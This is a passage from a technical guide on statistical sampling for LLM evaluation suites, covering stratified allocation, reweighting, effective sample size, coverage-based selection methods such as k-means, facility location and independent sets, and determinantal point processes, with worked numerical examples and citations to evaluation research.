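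To estimate the overall failure rate, the tester multiplies each stratum's observed rate by its share of traffic and adds up the results. This is the reweighted average in another form, since all prompts in a stratum have the same inclusion probability. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, prove that the estimate is right on average for the pool however the tester divides it and shares out the budget, as long as every stratum gets at least one prompt. The division and the budget affect only the precision. If stratum h has a share Wₕ of the traffic, a failure rate pₕ and nₕ prompts in the suite, the variance of the estimate is

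Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ

and its square root is the standard error. The formula leaves out a small correction for strata that the sample nearly uses up.

### Three ways to share a budget

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compares three rules for dividing a budget of n prompts among strata. Proportional allocation gives each stratum prompts in proportion to its share of the traffic, Wₕ, so nₕ = nWₕ. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number. Neyman allocation makes nₕ proportional to Wₕσₕ, where σₕ = √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) is the standard deviation of the pass-or-fail results in the stratum and pₕ is its pass rate. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) credits the Neyman rule to Neyman's 1934 paper.

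Neyman allocation gives the smallest possible variance for a fixed number of prompts. One extra prompt in stratum h reduces the variance by about Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ². If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, the tester can improve the estimate by moving a prompt into the stratum with the larger reduction. The variance is smallest when the reductions are equal, which happens when nₕ is proportional to Wₕσₕ.

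Suppose the operator of the fictional chatbot has a pool of ten million prompts and can test model A on only 1,000. The table adds two compromises to the three rules. One makes each sample's size proportional to the square root of its traffic share, and the other reserves 100 prompts for crises and divides the rest in proportion to traffic.

| Allocation | Writing | Coding | Health | Crisis | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, crisis rate |
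|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 600 | 300 | 99 | 1 | 0.39 points | 40 points |
| Neyman | 502 | 353 | 142 | 3 | 0.38 points | 23 points |
| Square root | 464 | 328 | 189 | 19 | 0.38 points | 9 points |
| 100 reserved for crises | 541 | 270 | 89 | 100 | 0.40 points | 4 points |
| Equal | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0.47 points | 2.5 points |

Stratifying hardly improves the estimate of the overall failure rate. A simple random sample of 1,000 also has a standard error of 0.39 points, because the failure rates in the three large groups are all low.

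Neyman allocation samples crisis prompts at about four times the rate of writing prompts, but this still yields only three crisis prompts. It would assign only about four even if A failed half of all crisis prompts, the failure rate at which results vary most. A tester who uses the best rule for estimating the average therefore learns almost nothing about how A handles crises.

Equal allocation measures the crisis rate well but makes the overall estimate about a fifth less precise. Most of that loss comes from having too few writing prompts, which account for 63% of the variance. Reserving 100 prompts for crises instead raises the overall standard error only from 0.39 to 0.40 points, and the crisis sample is still large enough to distinguish A's failure rate of 20% from B's 5%. Oversampling a rare group does little harm to the overall estimate, provided the tester records the inclusion probabilities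 and uses them to reweight the results.

### Choosing an allocation before testing

Neyman's rule requires the failure rates, which the tester doesn't yet know. Choi and colleagues suggest estimating them from a pilot of ten items per stratum, then using the estimates to allocate the rest of the budget. They add half a success and half a failure to each stratum's results, so that a stratum with no failures in the pilot doesn't get an estimated failure rate of zero. In the final calculation, they keep the pilot separate from the second sample, because simply pooling them can bias the estimate when pilot results have influenced the sample sizes.

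Such small pilots give little information about rare failures. A fails three times as often on health prompts as on writing prompts, but ten health prompts would still show no failures 74% of the time, compared with 90% for ten writing prompts. When none of the pilots contains a failure, the second stage uses proportional allocation.

Choi and colleagues compared the allocation rules on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, using the model's stated confidence to form the strata. They knew every correct answer, so they could simulate checking only 200. Over 5,000 simulations, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true rates. An unstratified sample of 200 would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was worse than not stratifying. GPT-5.5 was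 highly confident in most of its answers, and equal allocation used many of the 200 checks on the few others.

Liu and colleagues found a smaller difference. To predict which questions would be hard for the model under test, they had a cheaper model answer every question ten times, then grouped the questions into strata by how much its answers varied. The table shows the average squared error on MMLU-Redux, another exam, as a percentage of the error from simple random sampling.

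| Allocation | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Square root of stratum size | 86.3% |
| Neyman, with the cheaper model's estimates | 83.7% |
| Neyman, with the true rates | 82.8% |

Even the best result reduces the typical error by only about 9%. With 100 questions, the estimated version did better than the version using the true rates, which suggests that differences of a few points are noise. The method is also close to proportional allocation in practice, because a constant in its formula prevents it from sampling any stratum more than about 1.7 times as heavily as another. Across four benchmarks, it needed 15% to 28% fewer graded answers than random sampling for the same precision, which is useful when experts do the grading.

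The square-root rule needs no estimate of failure rates. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) used it to build an internal benchmark at T-Tech from about 100,000 requests a month. Many of these requests came from applications that fill in a fixed template. Under the rule, a template with 100 times as many requests as another gets ten times as many places in the benchmark.

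The resulting prompts were much more varied than a random sample, with an average distance between prompts of 0.953 against 0.653. They were less representative of the traffic, however, so the paper's claim that the method achieves this "without sacrificing representativeness" is too generous. On a measure that is zero when the benchmark and the traffic have the same mix of services, the benchmark scored 0.281 and the random sample 0.001. Weighting each template's results by its number of requests could largely restore the mix. The weighted result could still be biased, because within each template the method picks prompts that differ from one another instead of drawing at random.

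### Errors in shares and labels

A stratified estimate can be no more accurate than the traffic shares it uses. If the chatbot's traffic were really 50% writing and 40% coding, instead of 60% and 30%, A's true failure rate would be 1.62%, and the estimate would be 0.1 points too low. With 1,000 prompts, that error is well within the standard error. With 100,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.04 points, but the error from the wrong shares stays at 0.1.

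The tester can check how much the assumed shares matter by recalculating the overall failure rate with different shares, without running any model again. Model A has a lower overall failure rate than B until crisis prompts reach about 2% of traffic, twenty times the assumed share, so the tester can choose between them on overall failure rate without knowing the exact share of crisis prompts.

A classifier usually sorts the prompts into strata when the pool is large. Its mistakes do not bias the overall estimate if it sorts the entire pool, because the tester then knows the exact size of each stratum, misfiled prompts included. Combining stratum shares from one classifier with samples from another does cause bias. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, the models' stated confidence was often much higher than their accuracy, but it still worked for forming strata.

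The failure rate within a stratum is more vulnerable to misclassification. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the chatbot's crisis prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Crises are so rare that fewer than half of the flagged prompts would be real crises. Since A fails on only about 1.5% of ordinary prompts, its measured failure rate for the crisis stratum would be about 10% instead of 20%.

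Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, face the same problem at the image-sharing company Pinterest, where the labels come from a language model. If the labeller catches a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable content, the true share of violations is

(measured share − f) / (r − f)

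They estimate r and f from random subsamples of the content they measure, because a validation set chosen for convenience can give the wrong error rates.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights reduce the information in a sample. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, named after the statistician Leslie Kish:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Here wᵢ is the number of prompts in the pool that prompt i represents. The result is roughly the number of equally weighted prompts that would give the same precision. The first section's suite of 1,050 prompts, including 50 crisis prompts, has an effective size of 1,002, while the equal suite of 1,000 has an effective size of 544. This measure ignores differences in failure rates. Under the exact variance formula, which accounts for them, the equal suite is as precise for model A as about 660 proportionally allocated prompts.

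A single extreme weight can make a reweighted estimate much less precise. Suppose 999 prompts each represent 90 prompts in a pool of about 100,000, and one represents 10,000. The effective sample size is then about 92, and a failure on that one prompt raises the estimated failure rate by 10 percentage points.

This can happen when each prompt's chance of selection depends on a risk score, and a prompt that the model fails has a very low score. Pinterest's system adds a small constant to every score so that every item has some chance of selection. When the company sets up a new measurement, it increases the influence of the scores until the sample contains enough violations, but stops before the effective sample size falls too low. Strata also limit the problem, because all the prompts in a stratum share one weight.

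### Operational testing

Software engineers faced this trade-off long before language models. In operational testing, they choose test cases according to how often they expect users to send each kind of input, then estimate how reliable the program will be after release. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) later applied this approach to neural networks. It introduced DeepEST, which favours inputs that the network will probably get wrong and corrects the accuracy estimate for the unequal chances of selection. The same researchers' *DeepSample* (2024) combines several such methods in one framework and distinguishes them from picking typical inputs from clusters, which doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate.

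Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, applied the framework to DistilBERT, a small language model that they used to classify reviews as positive or negative. They compared seven methods, each with 200 reviews at a time and 30 repetitions. These are the results for 50,000 film reviews, with the model's confidence guiding every method except the random sample:

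| Method | Average failures found in 200 reviews |
|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 21.9 |
| DeepEST | 76.4 |
| Unequal-probability sampling | 78.8 |
| Stratified sampling | 79.2 |

DeepEST and unequal-probability sampling found about 3.5 times as many failures as random sampling, with broadly similar error in the accuracy estimate. Stratified sampling had the largest error of the seven methods, probably because of how it allocated its sample. To find so many failures, it must have drawn heavily from low-confidence reviews, leaving few places for the much larger group of confident answers.

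Unequal-probability sampling can draw the same review more than once, so its failure count can include repeats. In one case, 800 draws from a smaller dataset gave a count of 350 failures, although the dataset contains only about 141. DeepEST doesn't repeat reviews, so its count includes only distinct failures.

These results may not carry over to chatbots. A classifier gives a probability for each of its few possible labels, and a low probability is a useful sign that it may fail. Written answers have no equally simple signal. Liu and colleagues took a method that gives each question its own chance of selection and adapted it for models that write full answers. It did no better than random sampling on any of their four benchmarks. The signal from the cheaper model sometimes led to a low chance of selection for questions that were hard for the tested model, and the resulting large weights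 made the estimate unstable. Using the same signal to form strata worked better.

### Benchmarks with equal numbers for each hazard

Many safety benchmarks use equal allocation. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) contains 5,717 prompts in Kazakh, with between 506 and 562 in each of 11 categories. This design works well for comparing categories because, with about 520 prompts in each, a failure rate of 5% has a standard error of about one percentage point. However, the average across categories is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate in use.

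*AILuminate* (2025) presents an AI benchmark from MLCommons. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, and the overall grade depends on the share of all responses that break the rules. A system earns the top grade, "Excellent", if that share is at most 0.1%. A system that broke the rules on 1% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm, and on no others, would score 0.08% and qualify. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, where such a weakness would show. Hired suppliers wrote the prompts, and MLCommons warns that none come from recorded conversations with real users.

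*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the same criticism of general benchmarks. The average score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, does not reflect how often users ask about each one. The paper recommends weighting subjects by use and reporting results for the worst tenth separately.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, suggests multiplying the share of prompts that a model doesn't refuse by the frequency of such requests in real conversations. Its example uses an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, and frequencies from WildChat. Two of the published products don't match their inputs, so the last column here is recalculated from those inputs.

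| Category | Not refused | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

Refusal failures differ by a factor of about nine between categories, and the estimated numbers of failures in use differ by a factor of about 800. But frequency is a poor measure of importance, since answering a request for sexual content may do no harm, while one bad answer about self-harm could contribute to a death. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend weighting failures by severity as well as by frequency.

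A usage-weighted total can also reflect a product's popularity more than the model's behaviour. When Yu and colleagues tested models on scenarios involving teenagers who had attempted suicide, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yet the researchers estimated that the burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they assumed far more teenagers used it. This estimate helps a public-health agency decide where to act, but it doesn't help a school choose between the models.

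Reweighting corrects only the proportions of the categories and assumes that, within each category, the benchmark's prompts are as difficult as those users send. Kaur's comparison of AdvBench and HarmBench with real traffic gives reason to doubt this assumption. The two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as either differed from ordinary conversations, so they can't both be close to the same population of real requests.

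### Mixed suites and a fixed core

Some suites combine prompts from several sources to serve several purposes. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, uses 200 harmful prompts. Of these, 140 form a balanced core, with ten for each of 14 hazards, and the other 60 come from real conversations. Three categories, including hate, dominate the real prompts, so the researchers capped the number from any one category. The real prompts therefore show how users word harmful requests, but not how often they make each kind.

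*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system at the company Forum AI, first applied to AI answers about political news. The real-world prompts come from forums and social media and are only lightly edited. Experts write others to test unusual cases and adversarial wording. Synthetic prompts fill the remaining gaps and supply matched pairs, such as the same question asked from opposite political sides. The team labels every prompt by policy area, type of task and complexity, which gives 180 possible combinations.

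About 65% of the suite is meant to stay fixed from one evaluation to the next, while the rest changes with the news. The team can compare an old and a new model directly by running both on the fixed core. They lock the core before each evaluation and don't change it in response to a model's results, which avoids the weakness of suites built from old failures, such as OpenAI's challenging prompts.

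A score from the whole suite is harder to interpret because it depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model fails 2% of 500 real-world prompts, 12% of 300 expert prompts and 5% of 200 synthetic prompts. Its overall failure rate is 5.6%. If the next edition replaces 100 real-world prompts with expert ones, the rate rises to 6.6% although the model hasn't changed.

Forum AI's published description gives neither the share of prompts from each source nor any inclusion probabilities, so readers cannot reweight the scores to match usage. Even the real-world prompts come from a different population, because people may ask a forum different questions than they ask a chatbot. The expert prompts have no inclusion probabilities because nobody drew them from a pool.

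An operator with its own logs could still make a rough estimate by labeling a random sample of its traffic with the same categories and weighting the suite's results by the observed shares. This works only if the suite's prompts in each category are about as hard as real ones, and the expert prompts were written to be harder. Leaving them out of the estimate would help, but it would empty some of the 180 combinations. A safer design includes a random sample of real traffic, with its inclusion probabilities, as a separate part of the suite. Evaluators can use that part to estimate failures in use, and the expert and synthetic prompts to look for failures that the random sample would probably miss.

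## Clustering and coverage-based selection

Unlike stratified sampling, which depends on predefined groups, clustering and related methods need only the text of the prompts. The tester computes an embedding for every prompt in the pool, and an algorithm uses the distances between embeddings to choose a subset that covers the pool. This works even for a new pool with no labels or model answers.

The main methods differ in what they count as good coverage. A made-up pool of 14 prompts shows how. Each embedding is a single number, so the prompts lie on a line:

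- a dense group of ten prompts, at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9
- a small group of three, at 17, 19 and 21
- one stray prompt, at 27

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the methods work in the same way. The tester wants three prompts.

### k-means

k-means divides the pool into k clusters, each with a centre, so as to minimise the total squared distance from the prompts to their nearest centres:

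Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of prompt i and cⱼ is a centre. The algorithm starts with k centres and assigns each prompt to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its prompts' embeddings, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The final centres are usually not prompts themselves, so the tester selects the prompt nearest to each one.

In the example, the best three clusters are 0 to 4, 5 to 9, and the small group together with the stray. Their centres are 2, 7 and 21, and there happens to be a prompt at each. The dense group gets two of the three places because splitting it reduces the distances for ten prompts.

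k-means usually follows density in this way, but squaring the distances also gives outliers a lot of influence. If the stray moved from 27 to 29, the best clustering would give it a cluster of its own and leave the dense group with only one. The starting centres can add to the problem. A popular version, k-means++, picks each new starting centre with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest existing one. If the first were at 4, the stray would have a 41% chance of being second. *Improved Outlier Robust Seeding for k-means* (2023) proposes a change to this rule that makes it less sensitive to outliers.

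### k-center

k-center minimises the largest distance between any prompt and its nearest chosen prompt. The usual algorithm starts anywhere and repeatedly adds the prompt that is farthest from all those already chosen. The largest distance it leaves is never more than twice the smallest possible.

Starting from 4, the algorithm picks the stray at 27 and then 17. Starting from 9, it picks 27 and then 0, and leaves out the small group. It picks the stray second from any start in the dense group, and the number of prompts in a region doesn't affect its choices.

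Axiotis, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling*, object that this rule "tends to select outliers", which makes a sample more diverse but less relevant. They were choosing training data, but evaluation suites have the same problem. The most isolated text in a log may be a rare kind of request, or it may be a pasted error message or accidental keystrokes. *Greedy Strategy Works for k-Center Clustering with Outliers and Coreset Construction* (2019) reduces the risk by drawing at random from a group of the farthest points instead of always taking the farthest one.

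### Facility location

Facility location takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses near customers. It maximises the total similarity between every prompt in the pool and its nearest chosen prompt:

f(A) = Σᵢ maxⱼ∈A wᵢⱼ

A is the chosen set, and wᵢⱼ is the similarity between prompts i and j, which must not be negative. Finding the best set is usually too slow, so a greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the prompt that raises the total most. A given prompt adds less to the total as the set grows, a property called submodularity, which guarantees that the greedy algorithm reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

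Suppose the similarity of two prompts in the example is 10 minus their distance, or zero if they are at least 10 apart, and ties go to the lower number. The greedy algorithm first chooses 4, for a total of 75. It then chooses 19, which adds 28, and 7, which adds 10, whereas the stray would add 8. The final total is 113, which is 97% of the best possible total, 116, from choosing 2, 7 and 19.

The result depends on the distance at which similarity falls to zero. If that distance were 30, the first prompt alone would achieve 84% of the best total for three, compared with 65% here, and later choices would matter much less. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Coresets Before Score Sets* with real embeddings, where almost every prompt is at least slightly similar to every other. They keep only each prompt's strongest similarities and set the rest to zero. If they keep too few,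 all candidates look about equally good and the order of selection becomes arbitrary.

Yao and colleagues selected 70 to 200 prompts from about 61,000 in 35 benchmarks. They embedded each prompt together with its reference answer or other grading information, and set the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero so that prompts from one benchmark could not represent those from another. In their tests, facility location usually reproduced models' scores on the full set better than random selection or determinantal point processes, a family of probabilistic diversity methods.

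They also used the method to rank whole benchmarks by how much each adds to those already chosen. MMLU came first. MMLU-Pro, a harder test in the same style, is the second-largest benchmark but came 25th because MMLU already covered much of the same material. The 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics contest came 8th and the 2024 edition 34th. The ranking used only text, so it shows overlap in subject matter, not difficulty.

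### Independent sets

Graph methods treat each prompt as a point in a network and link any two that are too similar. They then look for the largest set of prompts with no links between them, known as a maximum independent set. The tester chooses the similarity limit, which determines how many prompts remain.

If example prompts less than 10 apart are linked, the largest independent set has three members: 17, 27 and any one prompt from 0 to 7. A greedy solver repeatedly takes the prompt with the fewest links and deletes its neighbours. It starts with the stray at 27, which has only two links, and then takes 17 and 0. If only prompts less than 3 apart were linked, seven prompts would remain, including four from the dense group.

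| Method | Order of choice | Dense group | Small group | Stray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 2, 7, 21 (no order) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| k-center, starting from 4 | 4, 27, 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Facility location | 4, 19, 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent set, greedy | 27, 17, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Facility location and k-means are better suited to estimating an average than k-center or the independent set, because only the first two take account of how many prompts each selected prompt represents.

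### Equal counts or cluster weights

The same clusters can serve either diversity sampling or representative sampling. If the tester takes one prompt per cluster and counts them all equally, small clusters have as much influence as large ones. Weighting each result by the size of its cluster turns the total into an estimate for the whole pool. If the fictional chatbot's four kinds of prompts were the clusters and the chosen prompts were typical of them, equal counting would give model A's earlier failure rate of 6.5%, and weighting would give the earlier 1.52%.

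Taking the same number of prompts from each cluster flattens the distribution less when the embedding has many dimensions. Quattrocchi (2024), in *Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures*, sketches why the best k-means centres, when there are many of them, have a density proportional to the data's density raised to the power d/(d + 2), where d is the number of dimensions. A region 100 times as dense as another gets about 5 times as many centres per unit of space in one dimension, but about 66 times as many in 20 dimensions. A suite made from hundreds of k-means clusters may therefore consist mostly of common requests, even without weights.

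Weighting by cluster size does not correct for selection as reweighting by inclusion probability does, because the tester did not draw the central prompt at random. Suppose a cluster of 1,000 writing requests contains 900 short ones, which the model always handles well, and 100 requests to edit long documents, of which it fails 20. The true failure rate is 2%. The central prompt is probably a short request, in which case the estimated failure rate for the cluster will be zero, and rerunning the same selection won't reveal the mistake. Drawing a prompt at random from each cluster removes the bias, because the clusters then serve as strata. With at least two random prompts per cluster, the tester can also estimate a standard error.

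Central prompts give a good estimate when similar prompts have similar results. Axiotis and colleagues state this condition as a limit on how fast a model's loss, a measure of its error, can change with distance:

|ℓ(e) − ℓ(c)| ≤ Λ‖e − c‖ᶻ

Here ℓ is the loss, e is an item in the cluster, c is the cluster's centre, and Λ and z are constants. In the example, the 14 prompts are on average 1.7 steps from the prompts that k-means chose. If the model's chance of failure changed by at most one percentage point per step, the weighted average of those chances would be off by at most 1.7 percentage points.

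The condition has some support in practice. Axiotis and colleagues clustered a translation dataset using embeddings from BERT, a small language model, and measured the loss of a much larger model, T5. On average, an item's loss was much closer to that of its cluster's centre than to that of a random item. Their method adds a weighted random sample, in which items are more likely to be chosen if they are far from their centre or in a cluster whose centre has a high loss. They also show that no method can succeed in every case. If a model fails on exactly one item and nothing about that item's position indicates the failure, a small sample will almost certainly miss it.

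Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, also used cluster weights but described the prompts differently. GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social science. The researchers compressed the ratings to three dimensions, ran k-means, and weighted each chosen question by the size of its cluster. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, this method used 1% of the questions to predict six models' full scores with an average error of 4.2 points, against 5.3 for a random sample. With 2% of the questions, it no longer did better than a random sample, with an error of 3.4 points against 3.2.

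They also compared k-means with k-medoids, which requires every centre to be an actual item and minimises ordinary distances instead of squared ones. On a collection of six older benchmarks, the average error was 3.7 points with k-medoids and 4.0 with k-means.

### Tests on language and image models

Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent and Distinctive*, tested independent sets on four benchmarks of 446 to 1,000 prompts, using published results for 66 models. They varied the embedding model, distance measure, similarity limit and algorithm, giving 2,563 combinations. For each combination, they used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the ranking of models on the selected prompts with the ranking on the full benchmark. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

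The paper's description of the method contradicts itself. It says the method links two prompts when the distance between them is at or above a threshold. This rule, applied literally to the 14 example prompts with a threshold of 10, would link distant prompts and keep the whole dense group and nothing else. But the paper also says that a high threshold links "only highly similar prompts" and that the result is as diverse as possible, which makes sense only if "distance" means similarity. The reported subset sizes don't show which version the researchers ran, because the thresholds fix the share of linked pairs in both versions. The code is available only on request.

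Whichever rule they used, the rankings changed little. The average correlation was about 0.97, and about 84% of the combinations reached 0.95. The threshold mattered most:

| Threshold (percentile of all pairs) | Average prompts kept | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 70 | 0.905 |
| 20th | 118 | 0.942 |
| 50th | 245 | 0.974 |
| 80th | 429 | 0.992 |
| 95th | 593 | 0.997 |

These figures don't show that choosing diverse prompts helped, because the study didn't compare its subsets with random ones of the same size. The models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro ranged from 17% to 90%, so a few hundred random prompts would probably also have ranked them well. And a subset that keeps most of a benchmark will agree with it however the prompts are chosen.

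Kjorvezir and colleagues suggest that a low correlation can be a good sign. If a benchmark contains too many similar chemistry questions, its ranking favours models that are good at chemistry, and a more even subset should produce a different ranking. This is possible, but 85% of the correlations below 0.95 came from the two lowest thresholds, where the subsets were smallest and chance has the most effect. Repeated runs with different random seeds agreed almost perfectly, although they may have picked many of the same prompts. Showing that a new ranking is better would require an outside standard, such as results from real use. The researchers also warn that heavy pruning may remove rare prompts that matter for safety.

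Agreement was lowest, at about 0.92 on average, on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions. The researchers attribute this to a weaker link between similar embeddings and similar performance on that benchmark. For example, two IFEval prompts might both ask for a letter to a landlord, but one might set a word limit and the other forbid commas.

An earlier study of image generators found that covering the range of topics was not enough. In 2024, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues developed *FlashEval*, a method for finding small sets of text prompts that rank image generators in the same order as a full dataset. They first tried grouping the prompts into ten clusters by meaning and choosing an equal number from each, but this did no better than random sampling. With 100 prompts, choosing those nearest the cluster centres did worse than random sampling, with a Kendall's tau of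 0.54 to 0.57 on new models, against 0.69 for a random sample. Kendall's tau is a rank correlation that compares the number of pairs of models in the right order with the number in the wrong order. The team then abandoned selection by text alone and used scores from existing models instead.

### What the embedding treats as similar

All these methods depend on how the embedding measures similarity, which is often mainly by topic. *HumT DumT* (2025) applied k-means to user prompts from the LMSYS chatbot conversations and found ten clusters, on subjects such as coding, life advice, pop culture and mathematics. Such clusters are useful for checking the range of subjects in a suite. But a life advice cluster could contain both a prompt about a quarrel with a flatmate and a message from someone considering suicide, and the prompt nearest its centre would probably be more like the one about the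 quarrel.

Embeddings can group texts by language more than by topic. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) took embeddings from the language model LLaMA-2-7B, without training it for the purpose, and compared sentences with their translations. In 36.2% of comparisons, a sentence with a different meaning was closer than the translation. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Swiss legal texts that exist in German, French and Italian. k-means appears to have sorted them by language, since a correction based on its clusters worked as well as one based on the true language labels. Source, genre and writing style can have the same effect, so clusters may reflect where the texts came from more than their topic.

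*CREST* (2025) translated a set of harmful prompts into many languages and found that the embeddings grouped by linguistic similarity. In a multilingual prompt pool, a diversity method may therefore pick the same request in five languages and treat the copies as five different prompts. That helps show whether a model is less safe in some languages, but it is wasteful for covering many kinds of harm. Kiepura and colleagues reduced this kind of grouping by removing the directions in the embeddings that separate the clusters, which also made it easier to match texts by meaning. Removing them is risky if the clusters reflect something the tester wants to keep.

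Embeddings can also place prompts with opposite meanings close together. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", whose embeddings are very similar because the words and their contexts are nearly the same. In tests reported in *Sentence Smith* (2025), embedding models mishandled negation in 29% of cases.

Changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous. *aiXamine* (2025) describes a test set that pairs safe prompts with unsafe versions made by minimal edits. For instance, a question about how to kill weeds in a garden is safe, but becomes unsafe with a different target. The set tests chatbots, not embeddings, but the two prompts in such a pair probably lie close together in an embedding. Selecting an independent set might then discard one as a duplicate, and facility location would treat one as covering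 the other. The condition for cluster weights would also fail, because a model might handle one prompt well and the other badly.

The tester has some control over what the embedding captures, because some embedding models accept an instruction along with the text. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) used one with the instruction to identify "the topic or theme", and a safety tester could ask for the user's intent or the possible harm instead. The tester would need to check that the model follows such an instruction well enough, for example by measuring the distances between safe and unsafe versions of the same prompt. The tester could also label the features that the embedding misses and run the selection separately within each label, as Yao and colleagues did with benchmarks. This ensures that each labeled language or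 type of harm is represented, and the embedding only has to separate the prompts that share a label.

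## Determinantal point processes

Like k-means and k-center, a determinantal point process (DPP) favours prompts that differ from one another, but it draws them at random. The tester can calculate each prompt's chance of selection and reweight by it, which k-means and k-center don't allow. Macchi introduced DPPs in 1975 to model fermions, particles that never share the same state. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) illustrates the idea with points in a plane, where a DPP's points spread out while independent draws leave clumps and gaps.

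The tester first computes a table L, called the kernel, with the similarity of every pair of prompts in the pool. For a set of prompts A, let L_A be the part of the table that covers only those prompts. The DPP draws A with probability

P(A) ∝ det(L_A)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and det is the determinant, a number calculated from a square table. If two prompts have similarity s to each other and 1 to themselves, their determinant is 1 × 1 − s × s, or 1 − s². That is 0.99 for a similarity of 0.1 and 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9, so the dissimilar pair is about five times as likely to be chosen. Two exact copies have a determinant of zero, so they never appear together.

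Geometrically, if each embedding is an arrow, the determinant for two arrows is the squared area of the parallelogram they span, and the determinant for three is the squared volume of the slanted box they span. The box is large when the arrows point in very different directions and almost flat when two of them nearly coincide.

The determinant is a stricter measure of variety than the average distance between items. A set made up of two groups of near-identical answers can have a high average distance, but its determinant is close to zero. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty et al., 2025) compared the two measures as goals for training a language model to recommend cities. Two cities dominated the recommendations when the model was trained on average distance, and training on the determinant produced a wider range.

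Some prompts are also more useful than others. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), which uses DPPs to choose varied responses from a model, gives each item a quality score q as well as a similarity s to every other item:

Lᵢⱼ = √qᵢ × sᵢⱼ × √qⱼ

The determinant of a set is then the product of its quality scores, multiplied by the determinant of its similarity matrix. In an evaluation suite, q could measure how clear a prompt is or how much harm a bad answer would do. A low score can also keep out accidental keystrokes, which the method would otherwise favor because they resemble nothing else in the pool. The embeddings need to have equal lengths, or their length will act as an additional quality score.

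An ordinary DPP draws a different number of prompts each time. A k-DPP follows the same rule but considers only sets of exactly k prompts. Suppose a pool contains two requests for a cover letter, one from a nurse and one from a teacher, with a similarity of 0.9. It also contains a tax question with a similarity of 0.1 to each letter. With equal quality scores, a 2-DPP draws the pairs with these probabilities:

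| Pair | Determinant | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's letter and teacher's letter | 0.19 | 8.8% |
| Nurse's letter and tax question | 0.99 | 45.6% |
| Teacher's letter and tax question | 0.99 | 45.6% |

The tax question appears in 91% of draws and each letter in 54%. If the tester gave the tax question a tenth of the letters' quality score, it would appear in only 51%.

### Random draws and greedy maximisation

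Nobody has to list every possible set to draw from a DPP. The standard algorithm works in three steps:

1. Break L down into its eigenvectors, which are independent patterns of similarity across the pool. Each has an eigenvalue λ that measures its strength.
2. Keep each eigenvector at random, with probability λ/(λ + 1). The number kept becomes the number of prompts in the suite.
3. Draw the prompts one at a time, with chances that depend on how strongly each prompt figures in the kept eigenvectors. After each draw, subtract the part of every remaining prompt that points in the same direction as the one just drawn. A near-copy has almost nothing left and is very unlikely to come next.

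For a k-DPP, only the probabilities in step 2 change, so that exactly k eigenvectors remain. *Data Curation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials by Determinantal Point Processes* (2026) describes a recursive formula that computes these probabilities in about N × k operations for a pool of N prompts.

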